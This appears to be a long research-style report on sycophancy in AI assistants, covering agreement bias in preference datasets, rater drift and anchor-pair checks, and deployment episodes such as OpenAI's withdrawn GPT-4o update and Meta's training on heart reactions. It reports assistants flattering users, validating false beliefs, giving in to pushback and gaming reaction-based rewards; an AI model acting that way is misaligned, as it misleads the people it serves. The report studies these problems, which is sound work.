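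The datasets also contain different kinds of conversations. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where 37% contain claims users make about themselves. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism. The two answers its users compare usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the stronger model. Language probably doesn't explain the difference between datasets, since the gap in Community Alignment's English examples was only +0.7.

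Three of the Meta researchers also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. The two extra graders found the smallest gap there too, but an outside team should still repeat the comparison.

Preference datasets also differ in ways other than how much they reward agreement. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) uses a method that finds the features raters respond to without a predefined list. Across seven datasets, the preferences it found depended on the setting, and Arena voters tended to vote against refusals. A preference for agreement measured in one dataset therefore may not hold for other raters or tasks.

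### Whether the bias has grown

If using assistants makes people favour agreement more, agreement bias should have grown since the first chatbots, and grown fastest among heavy users. The gap is 10.6 points in HH-RLHF (2022), 8.6 in Arena (votes from 2023) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (2025). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the bias has almost disappeared.

Comparing older and newer datasets can't show whether agreeable assistants have changed raters' preferences, because the annotators, instructions, topics and models also changed. The gap between how often chosen and rejected answers agree with the user can change even if raters' preferences don't. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 60% of the time when two answers differ in agreement. If answers differ in half of all comparisons, the gap is 10 percentage points. If later models give more similar answers,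 which differ in only 30% of comparisons, the gap falls to 6 points.

Comparing votes collected by one site over several years would remove some of these differences. No published analysis appears to have tracked agreement bias in such votes over time, but two have looked for other changes on Arena.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions stayed fixed and compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates. The share of voters who said that both answers were bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among returning voters, compared with their own earlier votes, it rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher in their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

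Choices between the two answers didn't follow this pattern. Among people who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat, with a margin of error of about 2 points over the seven months. A general rise in standards would produce this difference between scores and choices, because it would lower both answers' scores equally. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations, but their data can't separate this effect from other trends in the same months.

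Their result is relevant to how people's standards change, but it doesn't show whether people came to favour agreement more, because the records they used contain no prompts or answers. The stronger model's steady share of wins doesn't rule this out either. If stronger models were no more agreeable than weaker ones, voters could have moved towards agreeable answers without changing how often the stronger model won.

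Researchers could use the same records for an indirect test. They could measure each fixed model's sycophancy on a standard set of questions, then check whether the more sycophantic model in each pair gained votes over time. Many of these models can still be run because their weights are public. Even if the more sycophantic models did gain votes, sycophancy might not be the cause, because those models may also be warmer or wordier.

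In the other analysis, LMArena (2025) found that the weight voters gave to style features was "fairly stable" from April to July 2025, but it didn't include agreement among those features. The site also changed during those months. A new interface let people continue a conversation after voting and passed the winning answer to the next two models as context, so a voter's choice could influence the answers they compared next. The shares of coding questions and hard questions also grew.

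### Why Arena's published votes can't settle it

A direct test needs the text of the answers, the date of each vote and a way to follow each voter. LMArena's first public release of conversations, from 2023, includes all three, but its 33,000 conversations cover only about three months. The log Chen and colleagues used covers 16 months but contains no text. The fields LMArena lists for its 2025 release of 140,000 conversations include the full text and an identifier for each session, but no identifier that links the same person's sessions.

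Few voters stay long enough to show a change. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, fewer than three each on average. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 6% of voters appeared over at least a month, though they cast 29% of the votes. Even for them, the log records only votes on Arena, not use of other assistants. Someone who had voted twice but spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT might have used AI assistants far more than a frequent voter.

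The questions rarely repeat either. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that roughly 75% of each day's questions differed significantly from any on earlier days, and that the duplicates were largely greetings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that the same question almost never recurs across different pairs of models. Old votes therefore can't show how two groups of people judged the same correction of the same mistake a year apart.

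Researchers who study drifting preferences have had to make their own data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests a training method that gives older preferences less weight. One of its datasets starts with survey preferences from one country and replaces them with another country's over 100 steps. This is a fair way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences drift.

### A test with dated votes

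The solution is to collect new votes on the same answers. Researchers would choose a fixed set of answer pairs in which the user is wrong and only one answer corrects them, along with control pairs that involve no opinion. Every few months, they would show these pairs to a returning panel and a fresh sample of people, using the same instructions and screen. They would record the date of each vote and how much the person had used assistants. They would also repeat some pairs within a session to reveal inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency was systematic in two rating datasets.

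The analysis could be simple. Let $P$ be the chance that person $i$ picks the agreeing answer in pair $j$ at date $t$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q_j + c_i + g\,t + h\,U_{it}$$

The term $q_j$ accounts for everything about the two answers, including which is better written, and $c_i$ accounts for the person's lasting taste for agreement. The rate $g$ accounts for any trend that everyone shares, such as a reaction to news stories about flattering chatbots. $U_{it}$ is the number of hours the person has spent with agreeable assistants by that date, and $h$ is the change in agreement bias per hour.

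$h$ should be positive if the loop exists and negative if people tire of flattery. If $h$ were 0.002, a person who spent 100 more hours with such assistants over a year than someone else would end the year with an agreement bonus 0.2 higher. The proposed eight-week experiment would look for a difference of the same size.

Hours of use alone would be a poor measure, because an hour with a candid assistant might have the opposite effect. Participants could donate their chat histories, and a grader like the one from Meta could estimate how often their assistants had wrongly agreed with them. Chat histories would also be more reliable than asking people how much they use AI.

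A positive $h$ would still not prove that using an assistant changed anyone's preferences. A person who begins to want more reassurance for some other reason, such as a divorce, may start using an assistant more as a result. Sudden product changes could help researchers test for an effect of use. When a company makes its assistant noticeably more or less agreeable overnight, its users' exposure changes without their choosing it, and researchers can compare their next round of votes with those of people who use other assistants. For their own question, Chen and colleagues recommend randomly assigning people to use stronger or weaker AI, then having them rate the same saved answers and return later for a follow-up.

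A cheaper version could start immediately with HH-RLHF, whose answers and original choices are public. In the sample from Meta, about 2,700 HH-RLHF pairs contain exactly one answer that wrongly agrees with the user, and raters chose that answer 58% of the time. If today's raters judged 1,600 of these pairs under the original instructions, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 increase in the bonus, which would raise that rate from 58% to 63%.

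Today's crowdworkers may differ from those of 2022 in many ways besides their use of assistants, and answers from 2022 may now look clumsy whether or not they agree with the user. Control pairs from the same dataset would show whether raters had become less careful or now valued different kinds of writing. Comparing heavy users with people who have barely used an assistant would also help, though such people are becoming harder to find among professional online raters.

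## How raters' standards drift and how drift is detected

*Rater drift* is a change over time in the standard a rater applies to work of the same quality. Showing today's raters the answers from 2022 could reveal that ratings have changed, but researchers need to measure the same people repeatedly to find out whether individual people's standards have moved. Examination boards have done this for decades, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on whether an examiner read the essay in June or August.

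### Measuring how harsh a rater is

Examiners disagree even when they mark at the same time. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a 1961 study in which 53 people judged 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores.

The usual way to measure such differences is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). It splits each mark into contributions from the student, the marking criterion and the rater:

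$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives student $n$ a mark of $k$ on criterion $i$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the chance of the mark just below. The student's proficiency is $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty is $\beta_i$ and the rater's severity is $\alpha_j$. The last term, $\tau_k$, is the difficulty of getting a mark of $k$ instead of the one below.

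All these terms are in log-odds, like the score differences in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an essay either of two neighbouring marks. Choosing between the same two marks, a rater whose severity is 1 higher gives the higher one 27% of the time.

Eckes fitted the model to 307 essays from an examination in German as a foreign language. Two of 17 raters marked each essay, and an eighteenth marked two essays from each colleague's pile, so that the model could compare everyone. The raters were all trained specialists, but their severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40, a spread about a third as wide as that of the students' proficiency. For an essay on the border between two marks, the harshest rater would give the higher mark 8% of the time and the most lenient 90%.

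### Adding time to the model

To follow drift, researchers add terms for the period $t$ in which the marking took place:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \gamma_t - \delta_{jt} - \tau_k$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is a change in severity that all raters share, and $\delta_{jt}$ is how far rater $j$ departs from it. If a rater's $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.5 over a month, borderline essays that used to get the higher mark half the time now get it 38% of the time.

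*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) also considers raters who start to prefer middle or extreme marks, and the effects of practice and fatigue. Wolfe and colleagues tested their detection methods on simulated marks.

The shared term, $\gamma_t$, matters most for a feedback loop and is harder to estimate. If every rater becomes 0.3 harsher, the marks look the same as if every new student were 0.3 less proficient. Eckes's version of the model sets the raters' average severity to zero, so if researchers fitted it separately each year, the whole change would appear as a change in the students' proficiency.

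Examiners can separate the two explanations with *anchors*, unchanged pieces of work that raters mark again in later periods. If the marks on the anchors fall, the raters must have changed.

Anchors for an AI assistant should be pairs of answers, because a rater's overall severity cancels out in a comparison. They should measure how much raters favor an answer for agreeing with the user, so the pairs can be like those in the proposed test with dated votes, where only one answer corrects the user's mistake.

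### What examination studies found

Drift is common among examiners. In one study that Park reviews, Congdon and McQueen followed 16 raters who scored 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, and individual raters' severity differed significantly from day to day. McKinley and Boulet studied a clinical skills examination over three months and found significant drift even in some raters they had chosen for their stability. In other studies, raters received training or feedback, but neither stopped the drift.

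Statistical corrections also go out of date. Harik and colleagues, whose work Park also describes, used estimates of each rater's severity to adjust scores on a clinical examination. The adjustments worked within periods of one to two months, but after five to six months the old estimates no longer helped and could make scores less accurate.

Rater drift often had little effect on final marks. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises a study by the scoring company's own staff of three yearly rounds of a school test. The researchers used expert-scored responses as anchors. Mathematics marking stayed fairly stable, while raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On English essays, they became slightly harsher or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait they were marking. The researchers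 estimated that all this drift changed students' scores by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

Park simulated drift and likewise found that changes in severity hardly affected how accurately the marks sorted students into levels. Changes in how well raters could tell good work from bad mattered more.

Drift does less harm when it differs from rater to rater. If 100 raters each drift by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average typically moves by 0.05. If they all drift by 0.2 in the same direction, their average moves by 0.2. Drift can do more harm in training than in an examination, because optimising an assistant against the ratings magnifies small changes.

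The examination studies show that even trained raters' standards shift over days and months, but they give no reason to expect a shift towards flattery in particular. Unlike AI assistants, which can be retrained on new ratings, students don't repeatedly adjust their essays to match examiners' changing standards.

### How much answers vary without drift

People's ratings also change for temporary reasons, so a developer needs to know how often this happens before attributing a change to drift. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. *Non-attitudes* reveal nothing, because the person has no opinion and answers only to complete the task. *Constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, reveal something but can change with the wording or context. *Genuine preferences* reveal the most and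 tend to stay the same over time and across wordings. Some ratings fall outside this spectrum because the person misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases of unstable ratings from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, one person had given the same reply to the same message ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a genuine preference that was still forming.

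These figures don't show how often ratings change, because the researchers looked only at cases with a large change. They also matched the message, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation, so some people may have had a good reason to give a different score.

Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated the requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

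PluriHarms compared how widely each person's ratings varied within one type of harm with how widely random selections of that person's ratings varied. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the 18.6% doesn't measure people changing their minds. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts.

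Even so, the result shows another way to mistake a change in the data for a change in people. If consistent raters have different standards from inconsistent ones, a developer that tightens its quality checks will shift its labels even if no rater's standards change.

### Asking the same people again

Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated from one time to another. Many respondents may have had no settled opinion to report.

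Drift produces more changes in one direction than the other, whereas random changes roughly balance out. Suppose 1,000 people judge the business-plan answers in spring and again in autumn, and 310 of them change their choice. If 155 switch in each direction, there is no sign of drift, even though almost a third of the choices changed. If 180 switch to the agreeable answer and 130 switch to the candid one, the share choosing the candid answer falls from 62% to 57%. Chance would rarely produce so large an imbalance. With only 100 people, the same proportions would mean about 18 switches to the agreeable answer and 13 to the candid one, a difference that could easily be chance.

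For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having the same annotators rate 20 to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks. A cheaper option is to repeat about 5% of each annotator's items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate that person's consistency.

People's tastes probably change little in two weeks, so a retest after that time would show how often raters switch their choices through chance or mood. A developer could compare that rate with the rate over six months to study drift.

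### Changes in the question or the screen

Stated preferences can also shift because the rating task has changed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. After learning these rules, participants compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by its points or by how close its moves came to the best possible play, and the two standards sometimes favoured different routes.

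In one experiment, researchers showed people each route's value under one of the two standards, without telling them to use it. Their choices were significantly closer to that standard than the choices of people who saw no values. Star ratings similarly shift towards a predicted rating when raters can see it. Training people to use one of the standards also changed their choices in the same game, but in a new game only the training in counting points still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that judging the quality of play in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

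Changing only the question had less effect. Compared with the neutral wording, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question intended to promote a third standard significantly moved choices towards judging the quality of play instead.

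The rules and points stayed the same, so these interventions probably changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what they wanted. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and comparing routes on a grid is very different from judging advice about a quarrel.

A developer that rewords its instructions should check whether the new wording has changed the labels. It could randomly assign raters to the old or new instructions in the same week and have everyone judge the same anchor pairs.

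### A shift that many raters share

New instructions can affect every rater at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why averaging doesn't remove a shift that many raters share. Let $p_0$ be the chance that raters would normally choose a particular answer. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters whose state raises that chance by $\delta$, the share in the pooled data is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

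Collecting more labels makes the estimate of $\bar{p}$ more precise, but doesn't bring it back to $p_0$. In one of their examples, 20% of the labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the answer. If the normal chance $p_0$ is 50%, the pooled share $\bar{p}$ is 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly gives the answer a lead of 0.12, which raises its share of the assistant's output from 50% to 65% at the optimisation strength used in the business-plan example.

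Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters, working in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes a shift harder to measure but does not change its average size.

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree, but raters whose standards shift together can still agree. If every rater has a 62% chance of choosing a candid answer over a flattering one, two random raters make the same choice 53% of the time. If that chance fell to 30%, most choices would favour the flattering answer, but agreement would rise to 58%.

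In the Council of Europe examination data, the two harshest of the 18 raters gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, the second-highest rate of agreement among the 14 pairs of raters. Judged by agreement alone, they would have looked reliable, even though both were much harsher than their colleagues. Testing a reward model on labels kept out of its training has the same weakness if the same raters also produced the training labels.

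Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, with illustrative numbers. They focus on stress rather than exposure to flattery, and suggest that raters under sustained strain may start to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they don't claim direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's choices between an assistant's answers.

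The arithmetic applies to any cause that affects many raters in the same direction, and regular use of agreeable assistants could be one. It could affect more raters than poor working conditions at one company would, because people at many companies may use the same few assistants.

### A check with anchor pairs

A developer could look for such a shift during its ordinary annotation work. It would start with 40 anchor pairs and 40 control pairs, in which one answer is simply clearer than the other. Half the raters, chosen at random, would judge 20 pairs of each kind in January and the rest in July. The other raters would judge them in the opposite order. Both months would then cover the same pairs, but nobody would see a pair twice, so memory couldn't affect the results.

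The developer should also include a comparison group of raters who have rarely used AI. These raters should do little other rating between the two rounds, because reading assistants' answers is itself exposure to AI. They may differ from the other raters in age or occupation, so the developer should compare the changes in each group's ratings over time rather than their initial ratings.

Each rater also needs an exposure record showing which assistants they use, for how many hours, and how often the answers they rate at work agree with a user's mistake. The record should also include the dates of any changes to the rating instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose similar indirect measures for stress, such as the share of recent requests that were distressing and the length of work sessions.

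Suppose the check gives these invented results, with 200 raters in each group.

| Raters | Choice | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy exposure | Candid answer in an anchor pair | 62% | 54% | −8 points |
| Little exposure | Candid answer in an anchor pair | 61% | 59% | −2 points |
| Heavy exposure | Clearer answer in a control pair | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Little exposure | Clearer answer in a control pair | 74% | 75% | +1 point |

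The heavily exposed raters moved 6 points further towards the agreeable answers. In log-odds, their bonus for agreement grew by 0.33, while the comparison group's grew by 0.08. A cause that affected everyone, such as a change in the instructions, could account for the 0.08. The extra 0.25 is associated with exposure. Carelessness is unlikely to explain it, because these raters were as good as before at picking the clearer answer in control pairs.

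Each rater's results would be noisy, because each person judges only 20 anchor pairs per round. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 17 points, the 6-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. With 50 raters in each group, the margin would be about 6.8 points, too large to distinguish the 6-point difference from chance.

Anchor pairs can also show how much of a change in ordinary labels comes from the raters. Suppose the heavily exposed group's candid share in ordinary comparisons fell by 12 points over the same months. The drift measured on the anchors would account for about 8 of those points, leaving about 4 for changes in the requests or the answers, such as newer models that correct people more bluntly.

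A routine check of agreement between raters would probably miss this drift. Suppose raters choose independently and have the same chance of choosing the candid answer in each pair. Two heavily exposed raters would then agree on 53% of anchor pairs in January and 50% in July. But with the optimisation strength used earlier, an assistant trained on their January choices would give the candid answer 92% of the time, while one trained on their July choices would give it 69% of the time.

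The answers raters have just read could affect how they judge the anchors. Hughes and Keeling, in another study that Park reviews, found that raters gave essays higher marks after reading a poor one, even when they had model essays to refer to. A candid answer might similarly seem harsher after a run of flattering ones. To check, the developer could show some anchors during ordinary work and others in a separate session after a few days off. If the shift appeared only during ordinary work, the likely cause would be a temporary contrast rather than a lasting change in taste.

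The developer can't control how much its raters use assistants at home, but it can choose which answers they rate at work. To test whether exposure caused the shift, it could randomly assign raters to spend two months rating answers from either a more agreeable model or a more candid one, then give everyone the same anchor pairs.

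## What users of deployed assistants reward and resist

Ordinary users' standards could drift, as could those of paid raters. Changes in users' ratings can also affect later assistants if developers train on those ratings, as at least two large companies have done.

### Live reactions in training

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for much of 2024 and 2025, on users' choices between two answers. According to passages quoted on ziyunli's blog, ChatGPT showed users such comparisons millions of times a day.

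Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the choices to train later updates, despite warnings from some staff. Neither account specifies how much weight these choices had in training or what share came from long-standing users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main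 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.5 higher than an agreeable one on the main reward but 1 lower on a reward based on clicks. With the main reward alone, and the same optimisation strength as in the business-plan example, the assistant gives the candid answer 92% of the time. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.05 and the assistant gives it 56% of the time. If clicks make up 40%, that falls to 38%.

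The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in the trial were also more likely to come back daily. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked. Judging versions by how often people return also risks selecting one that has changed its users.

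After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. That version was milder but still sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was among the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

The episode is good evidence that live ratings can make an assistant more sycophantic. It provides little evidence about whether assistants change their users, because most people had the update for only about four days.

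OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon helps if people tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend on it.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta gives a more detailed account of training on live reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to an answer, but only about 0.1% of its messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They included extra examples with hearts, so that hearts made up 10% of the data, and treated every other answer as a negative example, even if the user had found it useful.

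They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
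|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treated every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so the models also learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In contrast, testers found OpenAI's withdrawn update too eager to keep people talking. The faults a model learns seem to depend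 heavily on which reaction its developer rewards.

Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the models agreed more with users who were wrong. But their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Mistakes like these could give agreeable answers an advantage if the other reward models didn't catch them.

Live reactions can also influence which model a company releases, even if the company doesn't train on them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted rate of heart reactions correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during live tests. The researchers suggest using these predictions, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

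### How users rate risky conversations

Several researchers at Anthropic have studied what users reward in conversations where agreement might do harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the potential to leave someone with false beliefs or value judgments that aren't really their own, or to lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, usually because Claude sycophantically validated what the user said.

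The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, even when the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or judgments in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. People seem to rate bad advice lower once they notice the harm, but many rate it before then.

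Users rated each conversation as a whole, so these ratings don't show that they liked the risky part, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Training also seems to weaken whatever preference the ratings reflect. When Sharma and colleagues had one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited disempowering replies, it chose such replies about as often as they occurred among the candidates.

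The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the trend. Either a feedback loop or a change in who gives feedback could produce such a rise. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 rated conversations are risky and another 40,000 are complaints about errors. If a better model halves those complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to 6.3% even though nothing else has changed.

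The researchers also suggest that people may have become more comfortable seeking advice or revealing vulnerability as they used Claude more. That would be an effect of use, but not necessarily a stronger preference for agreement. Following the same users over time could test whether use had this effect, but the researchers examined each conversation separately.

### When users push for agreement

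Users can also make an assistant more agreeable within a conversation by objecting to its answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't.

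Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If pushback had the same effect everywhere, this difference would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point, so it explains little of the higher rate in relationship conversations by itself. Claude may yield more easily in these conversations, or it may accept the user's account from the start because it hears only one side.

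Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In tests that continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when the topic was relationships. Anthropic can't say how much the new data contributed, because other parts of training changed too. But the method shows that a developer can learn from how users push back without rewarding the assistant for giving in.

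### Users who object to flattery

Many people notice when ChatGPT flatters them and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, and it supported them all. Others had compared its answers with Claude's or Gemini's. One person lost all motivation for a project after realising that ChatGPT's praise had been their main reason for believing in it.

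About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because the researchers found the posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy, then counted words associated with each emotion. Users who valued ChatGPT's affirmation often described trauma, mental illness or isolation. People may therefore want agreement in a crisis but find it irritating when they ask a technical question.

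Users dealt with flattery in ways that could hide their objections from a developer. About 8% of the discussion was about instructions for making ChatGPT more critical. Some users moved to another assistant, others stopped using AI for personal matters, and one said they had learned to skip the compliments. People who leave no longer give ratings, and people who skip compliments may never click thumbs-down, so the remaining ratings could favour flattery more.

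### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The change came closer than any other to a natural experiment on what happens when people lose a familiar, agreeable assistant. But there was no good comparison group, because most users switched at about the same time, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides how agreeable it was.

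Users began protesting within hours of GPT-4o's removal. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored the model within a day after requests from paying customers. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman admits that the company "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". It had expected nearly everyone to welcome a better model.

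By mid-October, Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could later choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that a December memo from Altman called for "better use of user signals" and for reaching the top of LM Arena.

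OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Complaints can therefore influence later models through a company's design decisions, even if they never become training data. The retirement led to another protest, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes partly to the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.1.

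### Why people resisted the cooler model

If months with an agreeable assistant had strengthened people's taste for agreement, GPT-5 would have seemed cold to them. But people may have resisted it for several other reasons, and the same person could have had more than one reason.

Many protesters were attached to GPT-4o as a particular companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed this attachment, and some users compared the change to a bereavement. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer assistants left people sadder about losing them. But a person can miss a blunt friend as much as a flattering one, so attachment alone doesn't show that people wanted more agreement.

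Other users had built their work around GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described this dependence, including one from a person who had used the model as a partner in a creative business. Some were angry mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. These people might have protested just as much if the replacement had been warmer.

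Some complaints were about lost abilities. Users in Lai's sample found GPT-5 less creative, and one commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) thought it struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing. Both views could be right, since a model can improve on most tasks and get worse at the one somebody relied on.

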